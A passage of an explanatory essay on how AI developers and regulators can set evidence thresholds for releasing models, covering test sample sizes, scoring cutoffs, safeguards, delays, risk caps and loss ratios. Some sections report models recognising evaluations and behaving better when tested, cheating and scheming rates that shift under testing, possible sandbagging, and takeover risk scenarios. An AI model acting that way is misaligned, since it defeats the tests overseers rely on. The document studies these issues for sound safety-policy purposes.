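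The 50% assumption is also hard to reconcile with a loss ratio of 100. Suppose that a model's harm is proportional to its harm rate, and that releasing either model brings the same benefits. If the dangerous model does twice as much harm as the safe one, *L* can reach 100 only if the safe model's harm cancels 99% of its benefits. Most people wouldn't call such a model safe. If the safe model is instead a hundredth as harmful as the dangerous one, its harm cancels only about half of its benefits at the same *L*, and the developer needs 463 prompts. The published sample sizes for a loss ratio of 100 are therefore probably about twice as large as they need to be. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about harm rates, which covers several factors of ten.

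### Correlated prompts and imperfect scoring

The sample sizes assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many variations on one template. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so each extra one adds little evidence. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, estimates how many times more prompts a test needs as a result, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between responses to prompts that share a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a developer that needs 915 independent prompts would need about 3,100 correlated ones. This is only an approximation, but correlation always makes a dangerous model more likely to produce a clean result, so ignoring it overstates the evidence.

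Published results often lack the details needed for this correction. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led Claude 2, an early model, to give a response worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

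Scoring also introduces errors. Developers often have another language model judge the responses, and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for the judge's mistakes by checking it against a small set of human ratings. If a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it will flag 5% of a harmless model's responses and 5.85% of the responses of a model with a 1% harm rate. Telling those two rates apart takes far more prompts than telling zero from 1%. Testers also have to know the judge's error rates precisely, or they might conclude that a model is dangerous when the judge is just flagging more harmless responses than they assumed.

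### Models that recognise tests

More prompts can overcome correlation and noisy scoring, but they may not help if a dangerous model detects the test. Suppose safe models never respond harmfully, and let *d* be the probability that a dangerous model detects the test and behaves well throughout. However long the test is, the dangerous model's chance of a clean result is at least *d*, so the likelihood ratio is also at least *d*. With *L* at 100 and even prior odds, the required ratio is 0.01, so no number of clean responses can justify release if *d* is more than 1%.

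*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result with two imaginary models. One shows some behaviour in every test and never in ordinary use, while the other shows it half the time in both. A score that averages over the two settings is 50% for each model, so it cannot distinguish them. In the paper's example of a misleading pass, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%, but if being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%.

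Current models are good at spotting tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. It also labelled only about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, which is a strong argument for simulation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models separate tests from real conversations in a more varied set of transcripts. Given one random test and one random real conversation, they would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

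Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

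The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

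In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they compared handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did, and a false description of its purpose moved the results the opposite way from a true one. A test that makes models look worse than they are would lead to false alarms rather than missed dangers.

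Developers therefore need to measure the effect for each model and test, which they don't always do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The report gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can tell whether *d* is below 1%.

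### Cutoffs for graded scores

Many tests produce a score instead of a count of failures, and the developer has to choose a cutoff above which it will hold the model back. Signal detection theory treats the scores of safe and dangerous models as two overlapping distributions, so any cutoff will produce some false alarms and some missed dangers.

The standard case uses two normal distributions, or bell curves, of equal width. Let *S* be the average score of safe models, *D* the higher average of dangerous ones, σ the standard deviation of both, and *m* the midpoint between *S* and *D*. The likelihood ratio of a score *x* is the height of the dangerous curve at *x* divided by the height of the safe one:

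likelihood ratio = exp[−(*x* − *D*)² ÷ 2σ²] ÷ exp[−(*x* − *S*)² ÷ 2σ²]

Taking logarithms and expanding the squares makes the *x*² terms cancel, which leaves:

ln(likelihood ratio) = (*D* − *S*)(*x* − *m*) ÷ σ²

At the best cutoff, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1/(*L* × prior odds). Solving for *x* gives:

*x*\* = *m* − σ² × ln(*L* × prior odds) ÷ (*D* − *S*)

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) derives an equivalent formula in a model of when regulators should block an innovation, allow it, or wait. The cutoff is at the midpoint when *L* × prior odds equals 1. A higher *L* or a higher base rate of dangerous models lowers the cutoff, so the developer holds back more models.

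In the invented example below, safe models average 40 and dangerous ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10.

| *L* | Prior chance of danger | Cutoff | Safe models held back | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 38 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 27 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 38 | 58% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 16% | 16% |

The top and bottom rows have the same cutoff because the bottom row's lower prior odds almost exactly offset its *L*, which is a hundred times higher. A developer in the bottom row releases 16% of the dangerous models it tests, which is less careless than it may sound because only 1 model in 100 is dangerous.

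A better test reduces the trade-off between the two errors. If the average scores were 30 for safe models and 70 for dangerous ones, with the same standard deviation, the cutoff for an *L* of 100 and even prior odds would rise from 27 to about 38. The developer would hold back 20% of safe models instead of 90%, and would still release fewer than 0.1% of dangerous ones.

Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, describe the opposite extreme, where the evidence can't separate the two possibilities at all and the best policy is always to choose the option with the higher expected payoff. A developer with a useless test would therefore base its decision only on *L* and the prior odds. In their laboratory task, people who had to respond before they had any useful evidence leaned towards the better-paid answer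 much less than they should have. Judging AI models is a very different task, but the result is a reason to calculate a cutoff rather than rely on instinct.

The scores of safe and dangerous models may not be equally spread out. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* explains the general rule, which is to scale each curve by how common its category is and by the payoff at stake, and to put the cutoff where the scaled curves cross. If some dangerous models deliberately underperform, their scores could be more spread out than those of safe models. The curves would then cross twice, and a very low score would be suspicious as well as a high one. A developer also needs scores from known dangerous models to draw their curve, and it may have very few.

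### The rule-out standard and the 5% level

A rule-out standard treats a model as dangerous until tests exclude the danger. Companies apply a version of it when they add safeguards because they "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous ability. In statistical terms, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, and testers keep that hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong enough.

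Feng and colleagues test the null hypothesis that a model's failure rate is at or above a stated tolerance, and a developer certifies the model by rejecting that hypothesis. The developer can err by certifying an unsafe model (wrongly rejecting the hypothesis) or by withholding a reliable one (wrongly keeping it). Their main illustration limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model to 5%, the conventional significance level.

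Two developers can both test at the 5% level but limit different errors, depending on which default they choose. In the example with averages of 40 and 60, a developer that presumes danger would release only models scoring below about 44. It would release 5% of dangerous models and hold back 36% of safe ones. A developer that presumes safety would hold back only models scoring above about 56, so it would hold back 5% of safe models and release 36% of dangerous ones.

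The cutoff that minimizes expected loss is the same whichever claim the testers call the null hypothesis, so they don't need to presume a model safe or dangerous by default. Minimizing expected loss does show when each presumption is reasonable. At an *L* of 100, it is right to presume an untested model is dangerous if the chance that it is dangerous is more than about 1%.

The default doesn't determine how strong the evidence has to be, and 5% is only a convention. A rule-out cutoff of 44 minimizes expected loss only if *L* × prior odds is 3.63, the figure Kaivanto and Steel calculated for significance tests in science. With even prior odds, this implies that a missed danger is 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The implied *L* is 33 if the prior chance of danger is 10%, and about 360 if it is 1%.

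The same problem arises with clean results. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean prompts are enough to meet the 5% level. Suppose a developer with an *L* of 100 compares a model with that harm rate to a harmless one. If the prior odds are even, the developer needs 459 clean prompts, so the 5% level is too lax. If the prior chance of danger is 10%, the developer needs only 240, so the 5% level is too strict.

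A fixed level has the practical advantage that nobody has to agree on a prior. The company usually knows the most about its own model and has a commercial reason to understate the prior chance of danger, so a regulator might prefer a cruder rule that the company can't loosen this way. The regulator could still choose the level with a loss ratio in mind. In the example with even prior odds and an *L* of 100, the regulator would allow 0.05% of dangerous models to be released, a hundredth of the conventional 5%.

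Regulators could also state the standard as a required probability of safety, much as courts do with standards of proof. Kaivanto cites an estimate that proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" means a probability above 99% but below 100%. Requiring a developer to be 99% sure that a model is safe implies a loss ratio of 99. The strong precautionary principle, read literally, would require 100%.

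## How safeguards, waiting and pausing change the threshold

A developer that can only release a model or hold it back needs one probability threshold. Most developers can also release a model with safeguards, so they need a lower threshold at which safeguards become worthwhile and a higher one at which release is too risky even with safeguards.

### Safeguards as a middle option

In the earlier invented example, a needless delay costs $5 billion and a missed danger costs $500 billion, so a developer with two options should hold back any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that safeguards cost $0.5 billion, whether or not the model is dangerous, and remove 90% of the loss from a dangerous one. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected losses in billions of dollars are:

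Deploying freely: 500*p*

Gating: 0.5 + 50*p*

Delaying: 5 × (1 − *p*)

Deploying freely and gating are equally good when 450*p* = 0.5, which makes *p* about 0.11%. Gating and delaying are equally good when 55*p* = 4.5, which makes *p* about 8.2%. The developer should therefore deploy freely below 0.11%, gate between 0.11% and 8.2%, and delay above 8.2%.

| Chance of danger | Deploy freely | Gate | Delay | Best option |
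|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.25 billion | $0.53 billion | $5.00 billion | Deploy freely |
| 1% | $5.00 billion | $1.00 billion | $4.95 billion | Gate |
| 5% | $25.00 billion | $3.00 billion | $4.75 billion | Gate |
| 10% | $50.00 billion | $5.50 billion | $4.50 billion | Delay |

Gating makes delay harder to justify because the safeguards have already removed $450 billion of the possible loss. Delay can prevent only what remains.

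The formula *p*\* = 1/(1 + *L*) still works at each boundary between options, but the loss ratio differs at each one. If the model is dangerous, gating it costs $50.5 billion more than delaying it. If it is safe, delaying it costs $4.5 billion more than gating it. The ratio of about 11 gives the 8.2% threshold. The same calculation for deploying freely against gating gives a ratio of 899 and a threshold of 0.11%. If this developer released a gated model at a 5% chance of danger, an outsider applying the two-option formula would conclude that its *L* was no higher than 19, when it is actually 100.

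The upper threshold depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

| Share of the loss that safeguards remove | Start gating at | Start delaying at |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10% | 45% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 8.2% |
| 70% | 0.14% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 1.8% |
| 10% | Never | 1.0% |

Suppose the developer believes that its safeguards remove 90% of the loss when they really remove 50%. At a 5% chance of danger, it will gate the model, expecting a loss of $3 billion. The true expected loss is $13 billion, which is $8.25 billion more than if it had delayed the model. If the developer instead believes that its safeguards remove only 50% when they really remove 90%, it will delay the model at an expected loss of $4.75 billion, which is $1.75 billion more than if it had gated it. Overconfidence costs more than excessive doubt in this example, which is a reason to be pessimistic about untested safeguards.

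A developer that is unsure how much of the loss its safeguards would remove can use the average. If 90% and 50% are equally likely, it should assume 70% and delay above 2.9%. It should average over dangerous models only, since a model capable of causing a disaster may also be unusually good at getting round its safeguards.

Kaivanto concludes more generally that nobody can say whether precaution is justified without specifying the measure. Each measure has its own losses when it turns out to be needed and when it doesn't, and combinations need separate estimates because measures can interact. A precaution may also create a hazard. When countries phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, some of the replacements proved toxic to laboratory animals, and many cost more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Such harms increase the loss from intervening whether or not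 the precaution is needed, and so lower *L*. A delay that sends users to a less careful competitor would have the same effect.

### Testing before deciding

A developer can also postpone the choice until it has run another test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* set a precedent in medicine with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result.

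De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive the testing and test-treatment thresholds from the ordinary treatment threshold. At the testing threshold, a positive result would raise the probability of disease exactly to the treatment threshold, and at the test-treatment threshold, a negative result would lower it to the same point. Outside the range between these thresholds, no result can change the decision. They cite estimates for patients with HIV, taken from doctors' decisions about hypothetical cases. For an unstable hospital patient who might have tuberculosis outside the brain, the treatment threshold was 3.4%. With a rapid test available, the testing threshold was 0.08% and the test-treatment threshold was 23%.

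For an AI model, holding back takes the place of treatment. In terms of odds:

test if the odds of danger exceed 1 ÷ (*L* × likelihood ratio of a bad result)

hold back without testing if they exceed 1 ÷ (*L* × likelihood ratio of a good result)

Suppose a test flags 95% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and the developer can only release or delay. The likelihood ratio is 4.75 for a flag and 0.0625 for a pass. If *L* is 100, the developer should test when the chance of danger is between 0.21% and 13.8%.

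These figures are for a free test. If the test costs $0.5 billion, mostly in lost time, the range shrinks to between 0.32% and 12.1%. De Rooij and colleagues similarly note that an invasive medical test may not be worthwhile for a patient just above the testing threshold.

The value of information is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. At a 1% chance of danger, the best decision without a test has an expected loss of $4.95 billion. The test reduces this to $1.24 billion, so the developer should be willing to pay up to $3.7 billion for the result.

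Safeguards sharply reduce the value of a test. If the developer can also gate the model, at the original price and with 90% effectiveness, its expected loss without a test is $1 billion, and the test is worth only $0.17 billion. The developer would gate the model if the test flagged it and release it ungated if it passed, which saves little compared with gating it either way. At an 8% chance of danger, close to the boundary between gating and delay, the same test is worth about $3 billion. Developers that already have strong safeguards therefore gain most from testing models they are considering holding back altogether.

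### Waiting when a release is irreversible

Sometimes the developer needs time rather than a particular test. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists three necessary conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

The chapter's example is a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. If the owner waits one period and the forest proves valuable, preserving it brings a total benefit of 320 and clearing it brings 140. If it proves ordinary, preserving it brings 60 and clearing it still brings 140. Waiting therefore lets the owner choose the better use in each case, including the 320 that would be lost by clearing at once. A standard cost-benefit analysis that compares only clearing now with preserving for ever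 leaves out this flexibility, and so makes clearing now look better than it is.

The same reasoning can justify delaying a model that is below the ordinary threshold. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and waiting three months will reveal whether it is. Waiting costs $1 billion if the model is safe, while releasing it now has an expected loss of $2.5 billion. The developer should therefore wait, even though it would release the model if it had to make a final decision today.

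That result assumes the release is permanent, as when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it. If withdrawal after three months would prevent 80% of the harm, releasing now has an expected loss of $0.5 billion and is better than waiting. Irreversibility lowers the probability at which waiting becomes worthwhile from about 1% to 0.2%.

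The OECD chapter points out that waiting gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, and that it can have irreversible effects of its own. Putting off action on climate change avoids spending that might prove wasted, but the planet warms in the meantime. The chapter also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value (the value of delaying an irreversible decision to learn more) mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Something similar may be true of AI, where disagreements about the basic losses are far larger than the value of a few months of information.

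Kaivanto would include quasi-option value in the loss from a missed danger, because a mistaken release destroys the chance to decide later with better evidence. That works when the choice is between release and delay. But a developer that already lists "wait three months" as a separate option, as in the example, would count the same benefit twice if it also raised *L*.

Some information arrives only through use. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, the economists who introduced the concept, assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not development went ahead. A developer can keep testing an unreleased model, but it won't see what millions of users do with it. Where use is the main source of information, a limited release may be more informative than a delay.

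In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it. Both expanding and waiting reveal whether the technology is harmful, but expanding risks permanent damage and waiting postpones benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either suffers less from the harms or gains more from success than society does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may have expanded by each date, which changes as evidence comes in. To set it, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology and relied only on its own information. The company may go more slowly but not faster. They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows it to have. The intuition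 is that a company with less to fear than society will slow down voluntarily only when it has learned something that would make society want to slow down too. The limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. But the model has a single company, so it leaves out the pressure to keep up with rivals.

### Red, amber and green lights

Kaivanto uses the cutoff for test scores to work out when a regulator should wait for evidence. If *L* × prior odds is very large, the cutoff is so low that nearly every model scores above it. A test is then very unlikely to change the decision, so the regulator should block the innovation at once, which Kaivanto calls a red light. If the product is very small, nearly every model scores below the cutoff, and the regulator should give a green light. Between these extremes, the score could fall on either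 side of the cutoff, so the regulator should wait and monitor (the amber zone).

The width of the amber zone depends on the quality of the test, *d*′, which is the gap between the average scores of safe and dangerous models divided by their standard deviation. It also depends on how large a chance the regulator will accept that a test result would have contradicted its decision. The table below sets this limit at 1%, so the light is red if fewer than 1% of safe models would pass, and green if fewer than 1% of dangerous models would fail.

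| Test quality *d*′ | Red light if *L* × prior odds is above | Green light if *L* × prior odds is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1/17 |
| 2 | 770 | 1/770 |
| 3 | 97,000 | 1/97,000 |

With an *L* of 100 and even prior odds, a regulator should block the model immediately if the best available test has a quality of 1, but wait for the test result if the quality is 2. Regulators therefore have more reason to wait when better tests are available.

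A worthless test leaves no amber zone, and Kaivanto suggests this could explain some of the polarization over AI. People who don't trust the science treat its tests as worthless, so they decide based on their own views of the losses. Some then demand a ban, while others want every restriction lifted.

In the amber zone, new evidence could change the decision, but it may not be worth the delay. A regulator still has to compare the value of that evidence with the losses from waiting for it.

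Kaivanto mainly aims to reconcile the precautionary principle with the innovation principle. The weak precautionary principle, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, calls for early protection against serious or irreversible damage, but only where it is cost-effective. The innovation principle, which European industry groups have promoted since 2013, holds that policymakers should fully assess how their rules affect innovation. Kaivanto reads its weak form as a demand to count the losses from false alarms. Both principles then require the same comparison of expected losses, with precaution prevailing when those from missed dangers are much larger and innovation prevailing when those from false alarms are. The stronger versions conflict because each rules out accepting more of one kind of loss to reduce the other.

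The reconciliation is sound but limited, because two people can accept the whole framework and still disagree about AI if they put different numbers into it. Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups will contest nearly every number.

Kaivanto's practical example is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months and on a limited scale. These limits keep the possible losses small enough for the product to stay in the amber zone while the company and regulator learn how large a loss a mistake would cause. A sandbox can suit a specific application, such as the medical AI devices that Britain's medicines regulator began testing this way in 2024.

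Kaivanto argues that general-purpose models are poorly suited to sandboxes. Their uses are open-ended, and their users include careless people and criminals as well as those who follow the instructions. Some models can run on private computers and spread across borders. A regulator therefore can't list every use and estimate the losses from each, as the calculation requires.

This objection also applies to full release. If nobody can estimate the losses from a general-purpose model, nobody can choose a threshold for releasing it in full, yet developers release such models anyway. Rough bounds on the losses may be enough to decide on both a sandbox trial and a full release. A more specific weakness of sandboxes is that the participants are supervised volunteers, so a trial provides little evidence about what criminals would do with the model.

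### A monthly cap on risk

A release decision happens once, but the danger from developing more powerful models builds up over months. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers several ways for the US government to slow that development. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. The group considers a cap on risk ideal, such as requiring each company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month.

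The group derives the 1% from a scenario in which AI, at full speed, would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. Regulation might reduce that risk to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Spread evenly over 18 months and three companies, a 40% risk comes to roughly 1% per company per month. A year's slowdown would extend the period to 30 months and lower the monthly figure to about 0.6%. The group notes that the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the maximum for any one month would have to be above the average.

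Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use these subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

The group calls its own 1% cap "enormously high" compared with aviation standards. The cap is also far higher than a loss ratio for human extinction would suggest. A two-option threshold of 1% would imply that a catastrophe is only 99 times as bad as one needless month of delay. But the group based the cap on what the United States could achieve alone, rather than on a comparison of the two losses. It estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, so a pause would prevent much less harm than the catastrophe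 would cause.

### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that wants to cap risk and stay ahead of a rival may not be able to do both. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines when it can. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's model, hazard is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI. State hazard comes from running the current model and accumulates with time. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model and depends on how far the company advances, however long it takes. Going slowly therefore adds state hazard without changing step hazard, so it reduces the total only if the company learns enough in the meantime. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that cut capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7% would raise the chance of catastrophe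 by 5.4 percentage points.

The timing of a pause also matters. Gan's scenario adopts the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75% risk at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety, would reduce that risk to 15%. Extra months of learning become less valuable as development proceeds, and after about month 16 they do more harm than good, because the model in use is already dangerous and little development remains to protect. Waiting can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's timing model also allows. If that research became three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge went out of date, the best time to start the pause would be month 9, though the final risk would be only slightly lower, at 27% instead of 30%.

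In the scenario, the ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The deadline is that no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, which leaves 30 months in all. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. The shortest time in which research could close that gap is:

minimum learning time = ln(final hazard ÷ ceiling) ÷ fastest learning rate = ln(57) ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

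The learning rate assumes that all computing power goes to safety research, and that this research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. At half that productivity, the learning would take more than 34 months instead of 17.2, and miss the 30-month deadline. No rule can satisfy both promises if productivity is below 57% of the assumed level (17.2 ÷ 30).

Gan then constructs a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Whether any policy can keep both when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed level is an open question.

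These bounds stay the same for full-speed risks of 25%, 10% or 5% only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. With the original ceiling and a 25% risk, the formula gives a minimum productivity of about 0.35 instead of 0.57. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rule and that safety research is easy to tell apart from capability research, which the AI Futures Project doubts.

A monthly ceiling on hazard is a weak guarantee by itself. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy is much safer because its hazard is below the ceiling for most of that time. Even at a productivity of 0.69, it leaves an 8% risk.

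In exchange for that safety, customers receive no services until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the government could be confident that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, the policy of this type with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of initial learning, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value. Evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore be valuable even if it revealed nothing about a particular model.

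Gan reports the loss of services and the risk of catastrophe separately. Without a loss ratio to convert them into one unit, the model's results don't show which policy is best. At the assumed productivity, the policy that gives up the fewest services, apart from full speed, loses 4.1% of them and leaves an 8% risk, while the more cautious one loses 13% and leaves a 2% risk. Giving up about 9 more percentage points of services to remove 6 points of risk is worthwhile only if the catastrophe is at least 1.5 times as bad as losing all five years of services. Choosing the 4.1% policy over full speed reduces the risk from 75% to 8%, which is worthwhile even if the catastrophe is only about 6% as bad as losing all the services.

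## What a needless delay and a missed danger cost

Many of the examples so far have assumed that a needless delay costs $5 billion and a missed danger costs $500 billion. The real costs are much harder to estimate. Even among calculations that count only people alive today, *L* can range from 0.03 to several hundred thousand. Most of that difference comes from assumptions about what the delayed model would have achieved.

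### The losses from delay

Lost revenue is the easiest part of a needless delay's cost to see, but it overstates the developer's loss. The developer saves the cost of running the model, and some customers will buy later. The lasting loss is the profit from the months of delay, plus the profit from any customers who switch to a rival and stay there.

During a needless delay, users lose whatever the model would have been worth to them beyond its price, which may be far more than the developer's profit. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies value a life at about $10 million or more when they write safety rules. If a new model would help hospitals save ten lives a day, a three-month delay would lead to about 900 more deaths, a loss of about $9 billion at $10 million per life.

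*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a sufficiently advanced AI might cure. But a developer can count only the deaths that its own model would have prevented, and for most models that is a tiny share of the total.

Delay also withholds the model from people who would use it for defence. A model that can help attackers exploit software flaws can also help defenders fix them first. Bostrom adds that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which a more advanced system might have reduced. Gating can avoid part of this loss if the developer gives defenders early access.

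Finally, a delay uses up a developer's lead over its rivals. A developer can pause for safety work while it is ahead, but it can use the same lead only once. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months long. The developer loses the lead's full commercial value, but society loses only if the rival is less careful or if the developer would have made better use of the time later.

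### Private and social loss ratios

A missed danger may kill and injure people, destroy property and interrupt business, and some of that harm can't be undone. The developer usually pays for only a fraction of it, because a court may not find the company liable, and the company can't pay more than it has.

In the invented example below, a needless delay costs a developer $4 billion in profit, but $3 billion of that goes to its rivals, so that part is not a loss to society. Users lose another $4 billion. A missed danger does $500 billion of harm. The developer has a 50% chance of being liable and can pay at most $40 billion, so its expected loss is $20 billion.

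| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost profit | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Rivals' extra profit | Not counted | −$3 billion |
| Users' lost benefits | Not counted | $4 billion |
| Total loss from a false alarm | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Loss from a missed danger | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Loss ratio *L* | 5 | 100 |
| Probability threshold | 17% | 1% |

Even without underestimating the danger, a developer that considered only its own losses would release a model with a 15% chance of being dangerous, when society's threshold is 1%.

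If the developer were certain to pay for all the harm, its *L* would rise to 125. This is slightly above society's *L* because the developer would still ignore the benefits that users lose from a delay. Insurance could have the same effect if premiums reflected the risk, but developers struggle to buy enough. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not get as much coverage as it might need for its potential legal costs, and says that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Such a fund can compensate victims only up to the amount it holds.

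Trout (2024) proposes that the US government take the insurers' place. Developers of models above a certain scale would have to join a federal programme that charged them according to the risk they created. This would give developers a reason to reduce risk even where no private insurer could cover the loss. But Trout notes that governments, like insurers, could not compensate anyone for extinction.

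### The price of a pandemic

Covid-19 is a benchmark for a large but bounded catastrophe, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help. Jones puts American deaths at 1.3 million and lost output at nearly 4% of GDP. At $10 million a life, the deaths cost $13 trillion. GDP is about $85,000 a person and the population is about 340 million, so the lost output comes to another $1.2 trillion.

The table compares this loss with a $5 billion delay. Its second row adjusts for age, because many people who died of Covid-19 were old. The adjusted figure is based on an assumed loss of 12 years per victim, with each year valued at $250,000, or $10 million divided by 40 remaining years of life.

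| What the estimate counts | Loss | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output only | $1.2 trillion | 230 | 0.4% |
| US output, and 12 lost years per death | $5.1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| US output, and $10 million per death | $14.2 trillion | 2,800 | 0.035% |
| 7 million deaths worldwide, at $10 million each | $70 trillion | 14,000 | 0.007% |

Lost lives account for most of the total in every row that includes them, so a developer that counts only economic damage will set its threshold too high. The bottom row applies the American value of a life to everyone. Poorer countries generally use lower values in their safety rules, and a developer that used those values would count a death in those countries as a smaller loss than a death in the United States.

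All these figures assume that holding the model back would have prevented the pandemic. If the attackers had an even chance of succeeding with a rival's model anyway, the loss from releasing this one would be half as large, and so would *L*.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Covid-19 left a record of deaths and lost output, but many possible AI disasters have no precedent. Insurers say they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's. The database would collect evidence about ordinary failures much faster than about catastrophes.

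*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests copying how the United States prices terrorism risk. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme in which private insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has run an annual "data call", in which it gives insurers a detailed scenario of an attack and asks what the attack would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and more than 90% respond.

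In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected, and each insurer estimates its losses, how much it would pay and how much the government would pay. Modelled losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants with a large release of radioactive material, exceeded $240 billion. If a delay costs $5 billion, a $240 billion loss gives an *L* of 48 and a threshold of about 2%.

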